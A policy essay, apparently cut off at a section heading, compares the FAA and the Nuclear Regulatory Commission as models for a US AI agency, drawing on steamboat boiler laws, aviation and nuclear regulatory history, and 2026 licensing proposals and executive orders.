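# The Federal Aviation Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for an AI agency: what carries over and what does not

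## Where the FAA and the NRC came from and what they do

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are U.S. government safety regulators. The FAA approves aircraft designs, pilots and airlines, and also runs the country's air traffic control. The NRC licenses nuclear power plants and the people who operate them, and regulates radioactive materials in medicine and industry. Both agencies can keep a machine out of use until its maker shows that it is safe enough. People who propose a single agency for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often have that power in mind when they name the FAA or the NRC as a model.

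A licence is the government's permission to do something that is illegal without it. The government can attach conditions to a licence or withdraw it later. A certificate is a written finding that a particular thing or person, such as a design, an aircraft or a pilot, meets a published standard. A certificate only informs people unless the law forbids operating without one, in which case it also works as a licence. American law requires certificates in this way for airliners and their pilots.

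### Steamboats, 1838 and 1852

Both tools are older than aircraft. The first federal safety law for a technology dealt with steamboat boilers, which often burst, usually at or near a dock. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that these explosions killed about 3,270 people across the country between 1816 and 1848. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe how Congress reacted to one spectacular explosion after another, at first without passing anything. When the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour in 1824 and killed 13 people, Congress promptly took up a bill, but it failed soon after leaving committee. After the *Helen McGregor* explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, in what historians regard as the first federal research grant.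 The Institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen.

Then in April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed a weak law that year. Local federal judges appointed inspectors to examine each boiler twice a year, but the law included no criteria for judging a boiler. It required inspectors to come "when called upon" and to give the boat's owner a certificate. The owner paid the inspector $5 a visit, which was the inspector's only income from the job. Inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also made an explosion *prima facie* evidence of negligence, so a court would presume the owner at fault unless the owner showed otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

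Congress tried again in 1852, after seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in eight months, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The new law set up a Steamboat Inspection Service at federal expense. Each year, its inspectors had to test every boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. They could order changes at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Boats had to carry safety valves, one of them in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it. A passenger steamboat that failed to comply lost its right to sail, because the law barred officials from granting it any "license or other papers". At the owners' urging, Congress also dropped the presumption of negligence.

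Langlois and colleagues reconstructed traffic on the western rivers, which makes it possible to compare death rates as well as death tolls. The table averages their yearly rates, excluding 1838.

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before any federal law | 3.5 | 27 |
| 1839–1852, under the 1838 law | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–1860, under the 1852 law | 0.2 | 3 |

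These averages overstate the effect of the 1838 law. Boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s, and when Langlois and colleagues accounted for that trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, they found that the law had no measurable effect. They did find an effect for the 1852 law. Extending the earlier trend, they estimated that there would have been 0.95 explosions per 100 million person-miles in 1853 without the new law; the actual figure was 0.22. By 1860 the estimate had fallen to 0.37, compared with an actual figure of 0.22, so part of the improvement would have happened without the law, but later.

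Even the 1852 result needs some caution. It rests on eight years of data, and better equipment had spread along the rivers just before the law passed, including a pump that kept feeding water to the boilers while the boat was docked. Langlois and colleagues attribute most of the sudden drop to the hydrostatic tests, which seems reasonable. They also suggest that federal research may have saved more lives than federal rules, but their statistics do not test this. Only 500 separate copies of the Franklin Institute report were printed, so few people on the rivers knew of it before the Commissioner of Patents reissued long extracts in 1849.

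The explosions continued despite inspection. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* burst on the Mississippi, in the deadliest maritime disaster in American history. Design World attributes the explosion partly to an excessive load and low water in the boilers. An annual pressure test would not catch either of these operating failures.

### Aviation: from the 1926 act to the FAA

Aviation companies asked for federal regulation before Congress imposed it. In the early 1920s pilots flew a few hundred feet above the ground to follow roads and railways, and they landed at night by the light of bonfires. Fatal accidents were routine. According to the FAA's *Brief History*, industry leaders believed that the aeroplane would never reach its commercial potential unless the government acted on safety, and at their urging Congress passed the Air Commerce Act. President Calvin Coolidge signed it on 20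 May 1926, when civil aviation was what another FAA account calls a "fledgling" industry. The act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, issue airworthiness certificates for aircraft and their major components, and investigate accidents. It also required the Secretary to foster air commerce.

Over the next three decades Congress and the White House repeatedly reorganized aviation regulation, often after a crash that killed a prominent person. The football coach Knute Rockne died in a crash in 1931, and Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico died in another in 1935. In 1938 Congress moved aviation out of the Commerce Department and into a new Civil Aeronautics Authority, with a separate three-member board to investigate accidents. The Authority could also set fares and decide which airline flew which route. Two years later President Franklin Roosevelt split the Authority into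 two agencies. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, back in the Commerce Department, ran traffic control, certified aircraft and enforced the rules. The Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules, investigated accidents and regulated the airlines' business.

That arrangement lasted until air traffic grew too heavy for it. On 30 June 1956 a Trans World Airlines airliner and a United airliner collided above the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board the two planes. The crews had been flying by sight in airspace considered uncongested. Air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, and the government had done little about the risk of collision. The crash was one of 32 midair collisions involving a passenger plane between 1938 and 1960, according to an FAA count cited by Lesley Kennedy on History.com. Of these, 22 were fatal, and they killed 456 people in total.

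Two more collisions, each between a civil and a military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958. That June, President Dwight Eisenhower called on Congress to act swiftly, in a message reproduced in the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. He signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, three months after Senator Mike Monroney introduced the bill. The act consolidated responsibility for civil aviation safety in a Federal Aviation Agency, under a single administrator and outside any cabinet department. The agency opened on 31 December 1958.

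The agency lost its independence within nine years. President Lyndon Johnson wanted one department to coordinate all transport, and on 1 April 1967 the agency became part of the new Department of Transportation and was renamed the Federal Aviation Administration. On the same day, another new body, the National Transportation Safety Board, took over investigating accidents.

Congress created the FAA in 1958, after a disaster caused by air traffic, to deal with crowded airspace and scattered authority. AI proposals most resemble an older part of the FAA's work, federal approval of aircraft. That began in 1926, when the industry was small and wanted the public to trust it.

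### Nuclear power: from the Atomic Energy Commission to the NRC

In nuclear power the regulator came before the industry. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, but commercial nuclear power became possible only when the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 law. The 1954 act made the commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the commission tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would stop the industry from growing.

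The commission's staff therefore had to write rules mainly to prevent a large release of radiation, an accident that no American power plant had suffered. As utilities ordered more and larger plants in the late 1960s and early 1970s, engineers, environmentalists and members of Congress fought over whether emergency cooling systems would work, whether the steel vessels around reactor cores would hold, and how probable a major accident was. They had no such accidents to count, as boiler inspectors had with explosions, so they had to argue largely from calculations and experiments.

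Critics said in the 1960s that the Atomic Energy Commission's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, the siting of plants and the environment. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote the technology and regulate it. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. According to the official historians Wellock and Boyle (2025), two agencies replaced the commission on 19 January 1975, the NRC, which took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Unlike the FAA, the NRC is led by a commission of up to five members.

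Llewellyn King, a journalist who covered the Atomic Energy Commission in those years, recalls in a column for *Public Utilities Fortnightly* that a few people recommended something closer to the FAA instead, because they feared that a free-standing nuclear regulator would develop what he calls "a negative dynamic". He thinks this is what happened. The column is an opinion piece, and King also believes that the old commission regulated scrupulously, but it shows that people were already comparing the two models half a century ago.

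No single accident led to the creation of the NRC. In 1975, after the agency was created, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a lit candle to look for air leaks. On 28 March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, although the plant did not release a large amount of dangerous radiation. Regulators had spent two decades writing rules in advance, but they still had basic things to learn from the accident. The NRC then put much more emphasis on operator training, emergency planning, and small equipment failures that can grow into severe accidents.

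### The two agencies in 2026

Bryan Bedford, who ran Republic Airways for 26 years, has led the FAA since July 2025. The FAA employs more than 40,000 people, according to its *Bryan Bedford* page. That is most of the Department of Transportation's staff, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) puts at about 52,600 full-time equivalents.

The FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* put its regular budget for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, at $22.6 billion. Money from the 2021 infrastructure law brought the total to $27.2 billion. For 2027 the administration has asked for $22.4 billion.

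Little of the FAA's budget pays for the kind of regulation relevant to AI. Air traffic operations took about $9.0 billion in 2026, and airport grants and equipment took billions more. The agency employed 13,164 controllers at the end of September 2025, about 3,500 fully certified controllers short of its target (Shepardson 2026, *FAA proposes to hire 2,300 air traffic controllers in budget request*). Safety oversight and certification, the better starting point for estimating the size of an AI agency from the FAA's example, cost $1.8 billion, about 8 percent of the regular budget.

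The FAA's money covers a wide range of work. The agency's *General Aviation Safety* (2025) gives the number of general aviation aircraft, which include private planes, business jets, helicopters and balloons, as more than 275,000, or over 90 percent of aircraft on the US register. Every airline also needs the FAA's approval, and hundreds of would-be carriers applied after Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. AVweb's *FAA Pilot Population Climbs Again In 2025* puts the number of active pilots at 887,519, including 370,286 students. The FAA estimates that companies and other commercial users had about 1.1 million small drones on its register at the end of 2025, and it oversaw 204 commercial space launches and re-entries in fiscal year 2025.

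The NRC is much smaller than the FAA. The president nominates its commissioners, the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and the president picks the chairman from among them. Ho Nieh has been chairman since January 2026. According to the NRC's *Chairman Ho K. Nieh*, he is the first commissioner to have worked as a resident inspector, an NRC employee stationed full time at a nuclear plant.

Congress gave the NRC $971.5 million for fiscal year 2026, enough for 2,802 full-time-equivalent staff. For 2027, the NRC requested $892.3 million and 2,606 staff, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. The agency has already shrunk below that staffing level. Its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* projected about 2,453 staff for 2026, after 357 people had left and 72 had joined in the first nine months of the fiscal year.

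The NRC's staff oversee a small number of very dangerous machines. The agency expects to oversee 95 operating power reactors in 2027, plus 29 smaller facilities such as research reactors and plants that make medical isotopes. It also regulates nuclear fuel factories, radioactive waste, and the use of radioactive materials in hospitals, universities and industry. Its programme for operating reactors alone had $411.6 million and 1,380 staff in 2026, or roughly $3.3 million and eleven people for each facility. The FAA's oversight budget would come to less than $7,000 for each general aviation aircraft, even if none of it were spent on airlines, pilots or drones. An AI agency could match the NRC's level of oversight if it dealt only with the few companies building the most capable models, but not if it dealt with every product built on those models.

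The NRC is overhauling its regulations and guidance. An executive order of May 2025 directed it to reform, and in a letter to Nieh the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. The committee questioned whether the agency had properly evaluated the combined effect on safety. One purpose of the overhaul is to cut approval times for new reactors to 18 months, and Nieh expects the work to continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, Reuters). Most writing about the NRC as a model for AI describes the agency before this overhaul.

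### How old and how common each technology was

| Federal law | Age of the technology | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | About 30 years of commercial service | 385 million passenger-miles a year on the western rivers, up from 31 million in 1825 |
| Steamboats, 1852 | About 45 years of commercial service | 1.4 billion passenger-miles a year on the western rivers |
| Aviation, 1926 | 23 years since the first powered flight | Regular passenger service was just starting |
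| Aviation, 1958 | 55 years since the first powered flight | Less than a third of Americans flew in 1956 |
| Nuclear power, 1954 | No commercial industry yet | No commercial plants |
| Nuclear power, 1974 | 20 years since Congress allowed it | Plants were growing quickly in number and size |

The steamboat figures come from Langlois and colleagues, and the share of Americans who flew comes from Jalopnik's *The 70-Year-Old Plane Disaster That Led To The Creation Of The FAA*. The 1926 entry is almost literally true. RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020) records that Western Air Express, one of the first American airlines with regular passenger service, began carrying passengers from Los Angeles to Salt Lake City three days after Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act.

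Calendar age is probably the less important column. By the end of the 1830s, builders on the western rivers had settled on one basic type of engine, but the causes of boiler explosions remained unclear through the 1840s, and the 1838 law gave inspectors nothing definite to check. By 1852, Congress could require a specific test of a familiar machine. The first aviation regulators dealt with less settled designs, but they could learn from frequent accidents, most of which killed few people. The Atomic Energy Commission had neither a mature commercial design nor a record of accidents.

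AI fits none of these rows well. Its products are already in everyday use, as steamboats were in 1852. But a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can do things its predecessors could not, so a good record with older models is weak evidence that it is safe. Proposals for an AI agency differ on how to handle this. People who worry most about a single catastrophic failure tend to want government approval before a company trains or releases such a model, so that the law comes before the industry, as it did with nuclear power. Others expect smaller, more frequent harms and would rather wait until accidents and research have shown what an inspector should test, as Congress in effect did with boilers. Waiting gave the inspectors of 1852 a test that worked, but boilers kept exploding for more than a decade after the first law before they had it.

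## Who wants an AI agency like them, and how to test the comparison

Proposals for an American AI agency often name the FAA or the NRC as a model. Some would copy a power, such as keeping a product out of use until it passes a safety test, while others would copy a structure, such as a commission with several members. A legislator learns little from the name alone, because Congress could give an agency the NRC's structure without its power to refuse a licence.

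### The proposals

In May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. At the time, there was no agreement on how to measure a model's capability for this purpose or which tests a safe model should pass.

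Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and published the essay alongside a legislative proposal from the company. The proposal would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A qualified outside party would have to test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

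Amodei chose the FAA as a model because aircraft, like cars and medicines, are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He borrows the FAA's power to keep a product out of use, but leaves open whether a government agency or private organisations, authorised and inspected by the government, would do the testing. The agency could block a model only over the four risks, not for spreading falsehoods or putting people out of work, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism.

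In 2023 and 2024 Amodei thought it was too early for rules like these. Anthropic had found with its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements could direct 95 percent of the compliance effort to things that hardly mattered and still miss some of the largest risks. The company therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that required developers to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to regulate directly, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed the danger to computer security.

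Amodei's evidence is stronger for some of the four risks than for others. He treats the cyber risk as already present, but writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind", so by his own account part of the proposal still rests on a forecast. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. The law would bind it, but a large company can afford outside testing more easily than a small one. Neither point makes the proposal wrong, and the airlines of the 1920s also asked for the law that regulated them.

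Amodei does not expect the comparison with aircraft to last. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon, and would then threaten humanity as a whole. Such systems might call for stricter measures, but he argues against writing them into law before the danger is clearer.

Others take nuclear regulation as their model. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has called for a body like the NRC, and a former safety lead at OpenAI wants rules like those for nuclear plants. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw the White House review of federal regulations under President Barack Obama, describes what such a body might look like in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). He wants five commissioners because a group deliberates more than a single administrator and brings more perspectives. The commissioners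 could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules, impose fines, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Congress might also require them to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of the agency's creation.

Sunstein is much less sure about licensing. He writes that the commission "might have licensing authority" and adds, "This is not clear." He says the same about the idea that AI companies should fund the commission. He would also like it to be independent of the president but doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow that.

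Sunstein has therefore settled most of the agency's form but not its main power, while Amodei has settled the power but left most of the form open. The two plans are compatible, because a five-member commission could run the tests Amodei wants and block models that failed them. But Congress could also pass Sunstein's plan without the licensing power, creating an AI commission that resembled the NRC but could not refuse anyone a licence.

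### Other agencies people want to copy

Some Trump administration officials publicly compared their plans for AI oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to test new medicines before selling them, inspects manufacturers, and can recall products.

Amodei mentions drugs as a fair comparison, but the same essay contains a complaint about how slowly regulators approve them. Approval typically takes seven to eight years in the United States or Europe, partly because regulators assume that most candidates do not work and many are unsafe. An AI model would be obsolete long before then. Amodei points out that models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the big AI companies.

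The tests also measure different things. A clinical trial can show how often a medicine harms patients who take it roughly as directed. Two of Amodei's four risks, cyberattacks and biological weapons, come largely from people who would deliberately use a model to do harm and keep looking for ways around its safeguards. An AI agency could still require companies to produce evidence before they sell a product, as the FDA does, but it would need a different kind of evidence.

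Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them, and can fine or expel them. Brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. A private regulator can offer higher salaries than the civil service, which could help it compete with AI companies for staff.

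A FINRA-style body would still need a law behind it. FINRA has power because federal law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. An AI company could leave a voluntary body if it disliked a decision. Amodei's option of private testers under government inspection is similar, and it also depends on a government that can make testing compulsory.

### US policy in 2026

The Trump administration has rejected compulsory licensing, at least on paper. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models.

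Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that, under that framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may help to choose those partners. The developer does not need the government's approval at the end of the 30 days, whereas an airline cannot legally carry passengers on an airliner without the FAA's approval of the aircraft.

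Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), takes this as further evidence that the administration wants to work with the industry voluntarily. The clause stops officials from using this section of the order as authority for licensing, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could replace the order. Tech Policy Press therefore overstates the clause when it reports that the text "explicitly forbids" an FDA-style approach.

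Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, nevertheless describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The order did not create a licence in the strict sense, since companies could still legally release a model without showing it to the government. But a voluntary arrangement can work like a licence if companies believe they would lose contracts or political goodwill by refusing. This would be worse than formal licensing in one respect, because a company under informal pressure has no published standard to meet and may have no formal decision to appeal. The FAA and the NRC publish their standards, so an applicant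 can see what it must prove and can challenge a refusal in court.

Amodei welcomed the order as a step towards a greater role for government, but his proposal goes well beyond it. A power to block releases would almost certainly need an act of Congress, and whoever drafts the act will have to decide which parts of the FAA and the NRC to copy.

### Three questions to ask about any borrowed feature

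Many features of the FAA and the NRC sound sensible when someone describes them alone. Three questions make it easier to tell which ones would be useful in an AI agency:

1. What job does the feature do?
2. What conditions let it do that job?
3. Does AI meet those conditions, or could a law create them?

People tend not to ask whether the conditions for regulation are in place. Congress didn't when it passed the 1838 steamboat law, which required inspections before anyone had a reliable way to test a boiler.

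Aircraft registration is a simple feature to try the questions on. It lets the government find whoever is responsible for a particular aircraft. The FAA could hardly enforce its other rules without registration, though registration does not make an aircraft safer. Each registered aircraft carries its number on the outside, where a witness can read it.

This works because an aircraft is a single object that nobody can copy cheaply, so each entry in the register corresponds to one machine. It also works because an aircraft has an owner and people can see it when it is in use.

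AI meets these conditions in part. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the government could find them all and require them to register each model when its training passes a compute threshold. A model's register entry stays accurate as long as the company runs the model only on computers it controls. But a trained model consists of numbers called weights, and once a company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can copy the model, alter it and run it in private, with no visible registration number to identify the new version. A thief who stole the weights could do the same.

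So an AI agency could borrow registration for developers and their original models, but not for every copy. Congress could also try to make models easier to track. Amodei wants developers to meet strong security standards for protecting their weights, and a company that met them would be more likely to keep its registered models in one place. Those standards would not help with open-weight models, which companies publish on purpose. Congress would have to restrict publication or accept that the agency will lose track of those models.

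### Are the FAA and the NRC the right agencies to study?

Most people who compare AI with aircraft or reactors chose the comparison by intuition. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to choose more systematically. They took every federal agency they could find data for and scored it on five qualities that an AI regulator might need. They could not observe these qualities directly, so they counted things that might correlate with them.

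The table shows what they counted and how five agencies scored. The scores are percentiles, so a 98 means the agency scored higher than about 98 percent of the agencies in the data. EPA stands for the Environmental Protection Agency.

| Quality | What the researchers counted | NRC | FAA | EPA | Federal Reserve | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Words such as "shall" and "must" in the agency's regulations | 97 | 98 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
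| Expertise | Share of staff with a doctorate | 88 | No data | 96 | 99 | 73 |
| Enforcement against powerful companies | Large fines since 2000 on companies now in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms | 48 | 78 | 98 | 86 | 100 |
| Risk assessment | Terms such as "risk-based" and "safety analysis" | 98 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| Attention to uncertainty | Terms such as "fault tree" and "scenario analysis" | 98 | 98 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
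| Overall | Average of the available scores, ranked | 98 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The NRC and the FAA both finished in the top 5 percent, so the popular choices are defensible. The NRC's 48 for enforcement is odd. The researchers found only $55 million in NRC fines on current S&P 500 companies, compared with $460 million for the FAA and $36.8 billion for the EPA. One fine of more than $30 million made up over half of the NRC's total.

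This is probably weak evidence of how tough the NRC is. The agency oversees few plants, and some of their owners, such as the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, could never appear in the S&P 500. The NRC can also order a plant to shut down, which may cost the owner more than a fine. Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem for the FDA, which usually makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them. Their interviews with five experts on regulation give another reason for doubt. Three named the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, as good at enforcement, but the department scored only in the 36th percentile.

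All the FAA fines in the data, from more than two decades, add up to less than 0.05 percent of the value of a $1 trillion company, and several companies that build frontier models are worth more than $1 trillion. Fines on this scale would hardly affect them, so an AI agency without the power to stop a release would need authority to impose much larger ones.

The EPA came first, scoring almost twice as much as the second-place Federal Reserve on the researchers' underlying scale, where the top agency gets 1 and the average agency 0.03. But part of this lead comes from the size of the EPA's job. It regulates air, water, waste, pesticides and much else, and its regulations contain 4.8 million restrictive words, about eight times as many as the NRC's. The study did not adjust this total for the number of subjects or companies involved.

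Financial regulators scored higher because the researchers counted the phrase "risk-weighted" as a sign of risk assessment. Banking rules use it constantly, since they require a bank to hold more capital against riskier assets. A single regulation on bank capital supplied 542 of the Federal Reserve's 1,165 hits, and a similar one supplied 549 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's 694. These rules do make banks estimate their possible losses, so the counts are not meaningless, but they are not proportional to how careful a regulator is.

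The interviews support the EPA's high position better than they support the banking agencies' position. At least one expert named the EPA as strong on every quality the researchers asked about, and one called it "just the best at risk regulation, period". Experts named the NRC and the FAA for two qualities each, and no individual financial regulator for more than one.

The study failed to measure how well agencies deal with rare disasters, the quality that matters most to people who favour the NRC. The researchers had planned to count terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "black swan", but the experts who checked the list agreed so little about which terms belonged on it that the measure was probably no better than chance, so the researchers dropped it. When they asked the five interviewees instead, two answered that no federal agency explicitly tries to guard against such events, and one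 named the NRC.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues present their results as a list of agencies worth studying and warn against reading them as a ranking. Their warning seems right, given that their method also put a regulation on train horns and another on growing hemp among the most relevant in the federal government. The method is better at finding candidates that people had overlooked, such as the FAA's own Office of Commercial Space Transportation, which licenses rocket launches and scored in the 98th percentile overall.

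The FAA's launch office may be a closer match for frontier AI than the part of the agency that certifies airliners. It oversees a modest number of expensive launches, many involving new designs, and requires the company to analyse the danger to the public before each licensed launch. The comparison fails after the launch, because a rocket's danger to people on the ground is mostly over within minutes, while a model may stay in use for years.

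### Do nuclear comparisons help or mislead?

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful in three ways, but accepts the large differences between the technologies that often lead critics to dismiss it. Nuclear material is physical and inspectors can detect it, while software is easy to copy and hide. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years, while private companies lead in AI.

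The nuclear comparison can supply concepts such as deterrence theory, which some writers have adapted to ask whether rival countries might sabotage each other's AI projects. It can also supply warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. An AI treaty that seemed to lock in one country's dominance could fail for the same reason. The comparison can also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed equally radical controls on atomic energy.

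Much of this literature concerns weapons and treaties. Many works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested such a body in 2023. A newer group covers safety regulation within a country and draws on the NRC and the FAA. Several of these works call for a single outside body to oversee AI companies. One proposal from this group is "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance. Hatz describes the group as quite optimistic.

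Her finding gives less support to copying the NRC than it may seem to. Hatz writes that the three uses do not require the close similarity that transferring a policy directly would. Giving an AI agency a particular NRC power is transferring a policy, so the differences still matter. Her choice of works also favours her conclusion, because she left out those that made no recommendations for AI governance. That would exclude a writer who concluded only that the comparison was useless. The review shows how scholars use the analogy, but it cannot show whether policies based on it would work, since hardly anyone has tried them.

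Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are pushing AI policy in the wrong direction. Her examples are comparisons to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic weapons. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and a crash programme would leave it less.

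She does grant the analogy one use, which is to show how much can depend on one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. That is an argument for some outside check on releases, which is what Amodei and others want from an agency.

Gibbons and Hatz disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because "nuclear" covers several different things. The Manhattan Project was a race to build a weapon, so an argument against using it as a model for AI does not count against the NRC, which regulates civilian power plants. Christopher David LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also discuss what the history of nuclear weapons can and cannot teach about AI, and conclude that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international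 frameworks.

The NRC offers more than one model. Its reactor rules are mostly meant to prevent accidents at a known site. Separate rules for nuclear material that someone could use in a weapon require companies to track what they hold and document each transfer. If Amodei is right that advanced AI may come to resemble such material, an agency would need rules more like these, but they would be hard to apply to model weights because someone can copy them without the original going missing.

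One of Gibbons's points about weapons does apply to power plants and aircraft. She notes that a nuclear launch kills people directly, while much of the harm from an AI model would come later, from people who use it maliciously. The NRC and the FAA approve operators and pilots as well as machines, so they can assume that a trained, identifiable person will be at the controls. No agency has examined the hundreds of millions of people who use a popular AI model. An AI agency that approved designs but not users would have to compensate by setting stricter requirements for the model or the company that runs it.

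## Choosing the mandate: safety, promotion and scope

Congress has to decide an AI agency's mandate, or purpose, before it decides what the agency may forbid. The mandate guides officials when they choose between a quick approval and another round of tests. The FAA and the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both began with a dual mandate, a legal duty to promote an industry as well as regulate its safety. Congress later tried to end both dual mandates, but only the nuclear reform changed much.

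### How the Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs collided

The commission spent far more on developing reactors than on regulating them. In 1969, only 3.8 percent of its $239 million for civilian nuclear power went to regulation. The share had risen to 14 percent by 1974, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), but the committee still called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". Between 1965 and 1970, the division's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, while its staff grew by only about 50 percent.

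The dispute over emergency cooling shows how the two jobs conflicted. If a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water, an emergency system was supposed to flood the core before it melted. By the late 1960s new plants were so large that experts no longer trusted the containment building to hold after a meltdown, so public safety depended heavily on the emergency system. The commission was building a test reactor in Idaho to study this kind of accident. According to a history by the NRC, the commission diverted money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it consumed. The commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called the breeder "a priority national goal".

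In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 percent of it escaped through the original break. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that existing plants were unsafe, but the result cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such accidents.

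The commission tried to keep the results quiet and did not even tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress. Utilities wanted faster licences, and Seaborg was asking President Richard Nixon to support the breeder. The commission then issued interim safety criteria before its own task force had finished studying the problem. When the news came out, critics called for a halt to licensing, and the commission had to hold 135 days of hearings. Its secrecy damaged public trust in nuclear power, which the commission was supposed to promote.

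One critic compared the arrangement to letting a fox guard a henhouse. King, who reported on the commission at the time, thinks the comparison was unfair. He saw its regulators challenge the rest of the agency, and he blames the Joint Committee for most of the political pressure. The NRC's history partly supports him, since it describes regulators imposing strict requirements over the industry's protests. But conscientious regulators could not fix the problem, because the commissioners above them, who set the research budget and decided what to publish, also wanted the breeder to succeed.

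James Schlesinger, who succeeded Seaborg in 1971, tried to change the commission's conduct without a new law. He told industry leaders that October not to expect the agency to fight their "political, social, and commercial battles", and said it would act mainly as a referee. He also accepted a court ruling that required the commission to take environmental reviews more seriously. Environmentalists were cautiously pleased, but the disputes over safety continued.

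### What the 1974 split changed

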